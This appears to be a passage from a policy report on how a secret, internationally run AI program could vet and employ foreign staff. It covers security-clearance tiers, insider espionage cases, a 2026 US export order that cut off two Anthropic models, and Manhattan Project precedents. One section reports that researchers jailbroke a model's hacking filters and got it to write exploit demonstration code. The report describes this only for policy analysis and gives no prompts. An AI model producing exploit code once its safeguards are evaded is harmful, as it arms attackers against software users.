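
Foreign talent is central to American AI. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. According to newer figures they cite from MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The same figures show that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions.

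The defense industry relies on immigrants too. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) reports that half of the industry's workers with advanced science and engineering degrees were born abroad, compared with 34 percent of such workers elsewhere. About 58 percent of computer scientists and mathematicians with doctorates were foreign-born.

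These figures overstate how many people the clearance rules exclude. Many foreign-born researchers have become US citizens and can apply for clearances, and some of the "foreign-educated" are Americans who studied abroad. AI companies do not publish how many of their technical staff are not US citizens, so the one-third in the illustrative case is an assumption. A secret American program would have found it hard to employ so many foreigners on its most sensitive work.

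Excluding foreign nationals would have a drawback even if the program could replace them. China recruits AI researchers through programs such as Qiming, so a researcher who lost access in the United States might take valuable experience to the country the rules are mainly meant to guard against.

### Vetting by degree of access

Rather than treat all foreigners alike, an employer can vet each person according to the damage they could do. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every post, whoever holds it, to one of five sensitivity levels:

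| Level | Type of post | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | From ordinary company access upward | Standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks, account audits |
| SenL-3 | Intermediate | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | High sensitivity | Verified interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel, two-person approval of critical operations |
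| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights | Intensive monitoring, special custody rules, restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a background form modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only staff at SenL-5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, so the British engineer would need that level to work on the servers.

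Khawam and Schnabel propose three grades of screening, with a focus on foreign staff. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests on dangerous subjects, including the Dutch and Chinese researchers, would face a review like the ITAR contacts test. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards, such as the British engineer, would need something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks, and questions about foreign influence and money troubles.

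Both schemes seem better than a ban based on nationality, because a citizen with access to the weights can do far more harm than a foreigner without it. But Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and an international authority would need that answer most. A private American company cannot search Dutch police or intelligence files, and it can check even less in China. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting without government help is good enough for SL5, even for Americans.

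State law makes private vetting harder. Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. These protections are fair for most jobs, but a spy could use them to learn what investigators had found. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. Thiergart and colleagues add that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how companies monitor staff after hiring them.

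Khawam and Schnabel suggest that federal agencies keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the state procedures for a few defined jobs. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) also want Washington to treat these companies' security as a national responsibility. After a transfer, the other eight governments might object if American agencies advised on who could work for the authority but withheld the evidence. A joint vetting board could help if each member agreed to share at least a summary of its findings.

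### Recent insider cases

The fear of hiring spies is well founded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about AI computing. Prosecutors said he pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. They also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make him appear to be at work while he was in China.

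Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying the files in 2022, so careful vetting when he was hired might have found nothing. His case supports continuous monitoring more than stricter hiring. Two-person rules would also have made the copying harder, though a colleague may help, as one did in the badge trick.

AI companies have tightened their defenses against espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. In August 2025 it made a veteran FBI agent its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

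Disloyal foreign employees are only part of the threat. Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data analysis company. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that foreign states might pressure staff after they were hired. An applicant with a false identity can get around a nationality rule by claiming to be American. An authority could catch some of these people by having each member government confirm its own citizens' identities, which a company cannot do alone.

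### When the employer is foreign too

American rules require a contractor, as well as its individual staff, to be cleared before the staff can handle classified information. The contractor must normally be organized under US law and located in the United States or its territories. Its security officers must be US citizens, and it must not be under unacceptable foreign control. An authority created by treaty would not be organized under US law, so it would need either a special exemption or an American contractor to do the secret work.

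If foreign governments were part owners of that contractor, the eCFR offers several ways to limit their influence:

- Under a security control agreement, minority foreign owners can have seats on the board, which must also include at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director. This does not restrict the company's access to secrets. It might suit a contractor in which the US held 52 percent, although the partners' power to block major decisions could count as control.
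- Under a special security agreement, a foreign owner that effectively controls the company keeps a voice in the business but cannot have a majority on the board. Access to the most sensitive information generally requires a finding that it serves the national interest. The Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Energy and the NSA can each withhold agreement for their own category.
- Under a voting trust or proxy agreement, cleared US citizens approved by Washington cast the foreign owners' votes. The company then faces no special limits on access, but the partners have given up the control that the treaty was supposed to give them.

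A transfer could reduce what foreign staff may see. The Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer (2025) allows foreign nationals to hold Limited Access Authorizations only if they do not represent a foreign government "or other entity". A British engineer who held one while working for an American contractor could lose it when the international authority became the employer. The treaty's drafters would need the US to change that rule before the transfer, or the program might lose some of its most specialized foreign staff on the first day.

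## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

In June 2026 the US government used export rules to control access to an AI model for the first time. The order covered every foreign person in the world, including employees of Anthropic, which made the model. Although the order concerned a commercial product and lasted only 18 days, it is the closest thing so far to a test of how the government might treat foreign staff at a controlled AI program.

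### Eighteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations doing defensive security work. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or a way around the filters. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

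Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials took the warning seriously. After a day of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick did not explain the requirement, but Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

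Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers that night. Its engineers met Commerce officials the following Monday.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the license requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

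| From | Customers with access to Mythos 5 | Customers with access to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected organizations doing defensive security work | General public |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | Approved US companies and agencies, as Anthropic reconnected them | None |
| 1 July | Approved US organizations | General public |

On 1 July, foreign organizations that had been using Mythos were still waiting to regain access, although export controls no longer barred them. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government about when to restore their access. The government therefore still had a say over foreign access after the order ended.

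### The security case

The government feared that a jailbreak of Fable would give anyone the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

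Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese one, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 100 security specialists, some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) quotes them as saying the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". They also thought Chinese models were only months behind, so the order was depriving defenders of a tool that attackers would soon have.

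Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government has published no evidence that it was more serious than Anthropic said. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says researchers from the center tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The gap in the safeguards looks small on the public evidence, although even strong safeguards can have a serious gap.

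Anthropic added a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Barring foreign nationals until then was an odd remedy, because an American could have used the same jailbreak.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce had never used one this broadly. Kessler told the committee that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense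 and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.
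- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the Act, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any such item.

The main objection is that using a model may not be an export. A deemed export requires a "release", meaning that a foreign person sees the controlled technology. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is a considerable stretch to call that a release. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough, and its opinions since 2009 had left remote use of software outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export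 control, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

One of the government's two possible replies is that access gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory could distill its own model from the answers it receives. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code.

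Rozenshtein suggests the better argument that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained what someone needed to build a cyberattack tool. But that would justify controlling only those answers. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

These objections would help a partner government that only queried the model from abroad, but they would help the British engineer who maintains the servers in the illustrative case much less. Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the part of a model that fits export law best, and the Harvard essay also concludes that giving someone access to them is probably a release. The legal theory is therefore strongest against the foreign staff an international authority would most need.

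Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. It claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and probably left the judge little to decide. No court has reportedly ruled on Commerce's legal theory, so Commerce could use it again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

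### Anthropic's foreign employees

Anthropic described the order as covering all foreign nationals, but the letter used the narrower legal term "foreign person". Employees with green cards were therefore probably exempt, and the ban mainly affected those on temporary visas. In the illustrative case, the ban could have excluded up to 670 of the 2,000 staff, depending on how many were permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

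Such an order would be much easier to carry out in a secret program than it was for Anthropic. The program's managers would know the nationality of everyone with access, so they could exclude the foreigners and let everyone else keep working. That might make a ban last longer, because few voters would notice if several hundred engineers at a secret site lost access to their work. Anthropic had to cut off all its customers, including Americans and federal agencies, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly.

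The letter of 26 June is more encouraging because it gave foreigners access through their employers. Once Lutnick had approved an organization, its foreign staff could use Mythos without individual licenses, whereas an ordinary deemed export application covers one person. If the US put an international authority on a similar list, one decision could cover its whole workforce. The partners would have to insist on a fixed term or a notice period, because Lutnick kept the power to remove anyone from his list.

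The exemption also had a gap. Read literally, it let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos without a license but not Fable, the same model with more safeguards. The gap lasted only four days, but it suggests that a hurried order can easily produce rules that make little sense to the people working under them.

The exemption is weak evidence that U.S. officials would accept foreigners in a secret AI program, such as a Dutch researcher training a classified model. The approved organizations were all American, and the exemption let their employees use a service without giving them the weights. It did not involve classified information, for which foreigners would also have had to meet much stricter clearance rules. The government's public case concerned outsiders evading Fable's filters and did not accuse Anthropic's foreign staff of anything. Readmitting them was therefore a fairly easy decision.

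### Reactions of allies and companies

Allied politicians took the shutdown as a warning. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. Before a G7 summit that week, Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada cited the episode as a reason not to rely too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI.

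Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He seems to be right about the motive, since American customers lost access too. But a hospital that loses a model is just as badly off whether or not anyone meant to harm it. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the producing state can withdraw access within days, even from allies. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and learn to run models on their own machines. An international authority could offer both, provided the guarantee also bound the Commerce Department.

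AI companies mostly responded by working more closely with the government. OpenAI agreed to the government's request for a limited launch of GPT-5.6, but called this a short-term step. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, as well as staff and computing power to help government testers.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Each jailbreak would get a score on four points:

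- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find it

The nine governments in the illustrative case could use a similar scale to agree in advance how serious a flaw must be before anyone may shut the model down. In June there was no agreed standard, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the flaw was serious.

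### The secret review framework

Kessler described Executive Order 14409 of 2 June as the current framework for releasing new models. The administration completed the detailed rules under it in August and has kept them secret. The order provides for classified tests and early government access, and it has the government and the developer choose "trusted partners" who can use a model before the public does. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both the assessment and the choice of partners take place inside government agencies.

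The companies that can see the detailed rules include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, and that in September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text.

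There is a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, because developers could train a model to do badly on them. But Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could do this and still publish a threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers would know whether the rules applied to them. The Center for American Progress worries more about favoritism. It points out that under secret rules, a president could make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other party's.

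The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's experience gives no clear answer. Its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute, saying it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer stance on international safety work.

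British testers can therefore see new American models early again, if the developers agree. But they lost and regained that access in less than three weeks, though no published rule changed. If the framework restricts foreign governments, members of an international authority could be subject to limits they have never read. The eight partners should ask to see the framework's text before they sign a treaty, and the treaty should state that it takes precedence over the framework.

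## How the Manhattan Project took in scientists from allied countries

Britain once bargained for a place in a secret American program, as the eight partners would. From late 1943, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took in scientists sent by Britain. This is only a partial precedent for a transfer, because the United States paid for nearly everything and kept the plants, the uranium and the bombs. But the project's records show what the United States let the visiting scientists see and who vetted them beforehand.

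### How Britain lost its lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need as little as a kilogram of uranium-235. Most physicists had assumed it would take tons. They had time for the problem partly because Britain barred them, as enemy aliens, from its secret radar work. Their memorandum led to a government committee, code-named MAUD, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

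British scientists shared much of this freely. Henry Tizard's mission took military secrets to Washington in the autumn of 1940, and Mark Oliphant, a MAUD member, pressed the committee's findings on American physicists a year later (Lee, 2022, *Crucial?*). In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries' efforts might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill took two months to send a cool reply. The biographer Brown blames Britain's belief that it was ahead, and an imperial outlook that blinded it to economic realities.

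In June 1942 Churchill proposed pooling everything on equal terms, but according to Lee, Roosevelt was no longer interested by then. The next month John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that its pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". Lee counts Churchill's slow reply in 1941 among his graver errors. A government with a good but small AI program could make the same mistake, since its research is worth most to a leading country before that country overtakes it.

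### The American cutoff

General Leslie Groves of the US Army took command of the American project in September 1942. That December James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior scientific advisers, urged his colleague Vannevar Bush to restrict what Britain received. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains that Conant thought allies should share military secrets only to help win the current war. Britain was not producing either bomb material, uranium-235 or plutonium, so learning how to make them would not help it fight Germany. Canada might retaliate by withholding uranium ore or heavy water, which some reactors need, but Conant thought the US could manage without them. He also argued that secrets would be easier to keep if fewer people had them.

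Conant saw that it would be hard to share research while withholding development, because the same people often did both.

Roosevelt approved restrictions that month. In response, Britain stopped sending information and scientists, and the Americans then ended the exchange completely. In the spring of 1943 the British kept asking for an answer. The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* records that Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's assistant, assured Churchill on 20 March that a reply would come soon. On 15 April he was still promising one, now by the following Monday.

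British officials meanwhile estimated what it would take to continue alone. An enrichment plant, a reactor and the reactor's materials would cost up to £69.5 million, when the whole British project was spending about half a million a year. They would also need 20,000 workers, and the reactor could take five years. The officials decided to seek American cooperation again first.

The cutoff hurt the Americans too. By March 1943 Conant had concluded that the bomb designers needed James Chadwick, the British discoverer of the neutron, and several of his colleagues. American companies were designing a plant for gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through very fine barriers. British scientists knew this method well, but by the time they returned, the engineers' schedules were too tight for any proposal that required major changes.

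Lee presents the settlement as a trade in which Churchill accepted American command of the Normandy landings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Roosevelt told Bush on 20 July to resume full exchange, a month before the two leaders met in Quebec.

### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Its first four articles set these terms:

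- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties except by mutual consent.
- The US president would decide what industrial or commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.

The fifth article created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian, although Canada did not sign the agreement. Churchill explained in a letter to the Canadian prime minister that Roosevelt had accepted his suggestion to add C. D. Howe, a Canadian minister (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). The committee would agree on each country's work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement's meaning. The agreement set no voting rule for the committee and left it under the governments' control.

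The same article set three rules for sharing information:

1. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything.
2. Scientists doing research and development could exchange information fully if they worked on the same section of the project.
3. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve "ad hoc arrangements" where these helped to finish the bomb sooner.

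Groves's biographer Robert Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, argues that Groves used the third rule to withhold the engineering knowledge needed to go from theory to producing bomb material. The second rule also helped him, because British scientists had no claim to the results of sections they did not work in.

Chadwick, Peierls and Oliphant reached the US on the day the Quebec Agreement was signed, but the American scientists could not yet discuss the work with them. American officials took two weeks to learn its terms. The Combined Policy Committee, which the agreement set up, met only eight times in two years and left most of the detail to a technical subcommittee of two Americans, Chadwick and a Canadian. The four could act without asking the main committee if they all agreed.

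Britain used its right of consent once, on 4 July 1945, when Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the committee, agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Nobody learned what would have happened if Britain had refused. The right also rested on a secret agreement that Congress had never approved. Roosevelt and Churchill promised in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat, but Congress ended technical cooperation by law in 1946. Members of an international authority would want their voting rights in a published treaty that the host's legislature had ratified.

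### What the British Mission could see

Chadwick led the group of scientists known as the British Mission. He decided that Britain should give up any wartime bomb project of its own and do whatever Groves asked. Fakley (1983), in *The British Mission*, an outline drawn from Margaret Gowing's official British history, gives the size of the main teams. Together with other accounts, it shows how far access varied:

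| Site and work | British access |
|---|---|
| Berkeley: electromagnetic enrichment of uranium | Complete, for about 35 people |
| Oak Ridge: the plant using Berkeley's method | Complete |
| New York: design of the gaseous diffusion plant | 16 experts from December 1943, most of whom left in January; the last few left by the fall |
| Los Alamos: bomb design | 19 people, in most divisions |
| Los Alamos: plutonium chemistry and metallurgy | None |
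| Hanford: plutonium production | None, apart from one visit by Chadwick |

The mission was tiny compared with the American workforce, which reached about 75,000 at Oak Ridge alone. The Manhattan Project therefore offers little guidance on running a secret site where a third of the employees come from abroad, as in the illustrative case.

Groves first wanted the British at Los Alamos to work as a separate group, with Chadwick assigning their tasks. The laboratory soon dropped the plan and put them in ordinary teams alongside Americans. Peierls took over from the American physicist Edward Teller in the theoretical division, and Oliphant ran the Berkeley laboratory when its director was away. At Oak Ridge, the chemist Philip Baxter became personal assistant to the plant's general manager.

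Once inside, a scientist's access depended mainly on his job. Anthony French worked on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb and later recalled that he never had anything to do with the fission bomb at Los Alamos. But designing a plutonium bomb requires knowing a good deal about plutonium, and Wellerstein notes that the British learned much about it at Los Alamos even though Hanford was closed to them. Conant had foreseen roughly this problem. An AI program would face the same problem if it let partners test a model but not learn how engineers had trained it, because testing a model well often requires knowing what went into its training.

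Personal relations mattered more than the committee. Fakley attributes the improvement after Quebec almost entirely to working-level friendships, above all between Chadwick and Groves. Los Alamos National Laboratory also credits Chadwick's diplomacy. Britain was lucky to have these friendships, but they would be an unreliable basis for an authority of nine governments, whose officials would change every few years.

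Chadwick also had British interests to protect. In the summer of 1944 he tried to keep the physicist Klaus Fuchs in New York, in case Britain built its own diffusion plant. In a letter reproduced by Chadwick and Cathcart, he asked a colleague to make sure that Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, did not request Fuchs for Los Alamos. Chadwick did not want Groves to hear the real reason. Fuchs went to Los Alamos that August anyway. Staff on loan to an AI authority could expect similar instructions from their governments, especially if those governments still paid their salaries, as Britain did for Fuchs.

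### Who checked the visitors

Groves accepted an assurance from the British authorities in Washington that their security service had cleared every member of the British Mission before departure, and he did not investigate the members himself. The FBI did not check them either. It had agreed in April 1943 not to investigate the project's staff unless military intelligence asked for help, and the project never asked it to investigate the mission. Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, therefore had to pass only British vetting.

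The arrangement took effect quickly. Frisch arrived at Los Alamos on 13 December 1943, less than four months after the Quebec Agreement. The British engineer in the illustrative case would have to go through more steps today.

Groves could also be flexible about nationality. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, had refused to take British or American citizenship, and Groves admitted him after Chadwick intervened. Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark, visited as a consultant. The Berkeley team included Australians and New Zealanders. In practice, a British sponsor could bring in people from countries that had no agreement with Washington.

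The United States kept relying on British vetting after the war. In 1950 the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that had taken over the project, said the commission accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those countries accepted American ones. NATO members accept one another's vetting in much the same way today.

### Montreal and the French scientists

Canada's National Research Council ran the Montreal laboratory with Britain under a separate arrangement. The laboratory took over reactor research that had begun at Cambridge and grew to more than 300 people, about half of them Canadians. Its first director, Hans von Halban, had worked in Paris with Lew Kowarski and Frédéric Joliot. When Germany invaded France in 1940, Halban and Kowarski escaped to England with the French stock of heavy water. Kowarski recounts the journey in the National Museum of Nuclear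 Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview*.

The Americans did not entirely trust the French scientists, some of whom had communist friends. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Manhattan Project*, Britain placed the French scientists in Canada partly to keep some independence from the American project.

That independence was limited, because the Montreal laboratory needed heavy water and the US had contracted for the output of the only major plant on the continent, in British Columbia. In 1944 Britain and Canada agreed to pay for a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, and Groves agreed to supply the heavy water. The US allowed the laboratory data from the American research reactors but nothing from Hanford or about plutonium. A small test reactor started up at Chalk River on 5 September 1945, three days after Japan's formal surrender. A host that controls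 the supply of chips could hold back a partner's AI laboratory in much the same way.

The French scientists had also made commitments before the Quebec Agreement. In 1939 Joliot's team had filed patents on nuclear energy for a French state research fund. Britain wanted those rights, so in 1942 it agreed with Halban and Kowarski that France would receive rights for its own territories in return. A year later, in the Quebec Agreement, Churchill promised Roosevelt not to give third parties any information without American consent. According to Groves, the British had not told him about their obligations to France.

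The conflict came into the open after the liberation of Paris. Three of the French scientists had already told General de Gaulle about the bomb when he visited Ottawa in July 1944. That November Anderson let Halban, whom John Cockcroft had replaced as director, travel to Paris and meet Joliot, who had joined the Communist Party. Halban maintained that he had revealed no secrets. Groves was furious, and for about a year the Americans kept Halban from working on atomic energy or leaving North America. The US Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) lists the return of the French scientists under "New Partnership Strains".

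The French scientists eventually went home, and Kowarski supervised the first French reactors. No agreement between Washington and London could make them forget what they had learned. An AI authority might do better if each member had to declare its commitments to outsiders before the transfer, including patents, licenses and understandings with companies. It would also need rules on what departing staff may tell their own governments, and should settle them before anyone wants to leave.

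### What the visitors contributed and took home

The British contributed a lot to the bomb for such a small group. James Tuck proposed explosive lenses, which shape a blast so that it compresses the plutonium evenly. Frisch led the group that first demonstrated how much uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction. Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting consultant, helped explain why a material can become unstable under a blast. Fakley lists six British scientists who headed joint groups at Los Alamos, nearly a third of the British team, although some other accounts list only four.

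British advice on enrichment was mixed. The experts who arrived in December 1943 correctly judged which of two competing barriers for the diffusion plant was better, and Groves adopted it after hearing them. A Welsh factory supplied 5,000 tons of nickel powder for the barrier. But the same experts offended their hosts by saying the plant was unlikely to work before the end of 1946, when in fact it was producing enriched uranium by June 1945.

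People who worked on the project disagreed about how much the British contribution mattered. The American official history quoted by Lee called the British technical contribution "practically nil". Groves described British help as useful but not vital, though he also said there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima without Britain's early interest. Bethe, who was well placed to judge his own theoretical division, considered the mission "absolutely essential" to it, but theory was a small part of a project that consisted mostly of factories. Lee concludes that the US would have built the bomb before Germany with or without the British, but that the British had far more influence than such a small group normally would. That seems fair, and it means that a host could reasonably decide it did not need its partners, which would weaken their position in any later dispute.

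Britain's own gain is clearer, because its scientists came home knowing how to design a bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952. Fakley reports that when Britain and the United States compared their weapons work in 1958, after more than a decade apart, they found it remarkably similar. The British had started with a serious gap in their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, one of the subjects closed to them at Los Alamos. The American restrictions left Britain with more to work out for itself but did not stop it from becoming a nuclear power.

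## Scientists in the allied missions who spied for the Soviet Union

Britain learned to build a bomb from its scientists' years in North America, and so did the Soviet Union, because at least two of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Alan Nunn May, were passing it what they learned. Their cases became a standard argument against admitting foreigners to secret programs. But at least five Americans on the Manhattan Project also spied, and the public learned about four of them only decades later.

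### What the vetters knew about Fuchs

Fuchs joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, says the British government knew by 1941 that the Gestapo had named him as a communist, but could not check the charge. Prime Minister Clement Attlee later told Parliament that the Gestapo accused everybody of communism and that inquiries had found nothing to support the charge against Fuchs. The writer Rebecca West gave a different account, in which a British tribunal accepted his party membership as proof that he opposed the Nazis. If she was right, the tribunal counted in his favor a party membership that other British officials could not confirm.

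Britain interned Fuchs as an enemy alien in 1940 and sent him to a camp in Canada. After Fuchs was released, Rudolf Peierls asked him to help with war work in Birmingham, which turned out to be Tube Alloys, the British bomb project. Fuchs had security clearance from 1941, according to History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2020). Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *What did you do to them Klaus?*, add that MI5, the domestic security service, had concerns about him and that Peierls vouched for him. He became a British citizen in 1942.

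MI5 considered Fuchs again before he left for the United States. One officer, Major Garrett, thought he would be "rather safer in America", where he would find it harder to meet communists. British officials also chose not to tell the Americans too much about his background. Groves therefore accepted Britain's assurance without knowing the weak points in the judgment behind it.

After the war, Fuchs went to Harwell, Britain's atomic research center, and soon headed its theoretical physics division. In 1946 another MI5 officer, Michael Serpell, warned that his quiet political behavior did nothing to reduce the danger. Harwell's security officer was worried too, and MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947. It found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

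According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, his biographer Frank Close thinks MI5 should have caught him earlier, while MI5 believed it knew too little to justify banning him. A lack of evidence is a good reason not to prosecute someone, but a weaker reason to give him access to the most secret work of the war. The main argument for taking the risk was that he was very good at his work. Bethe called him one of the most valuable members of the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

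### What Fuchs passed on

According to a file summary in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, Fuchs volunteered his services in 1942. He met Soviet agents in Britain every two or three months. At first he handed over only papers he had written himself, but he was soon giving them everything he had.

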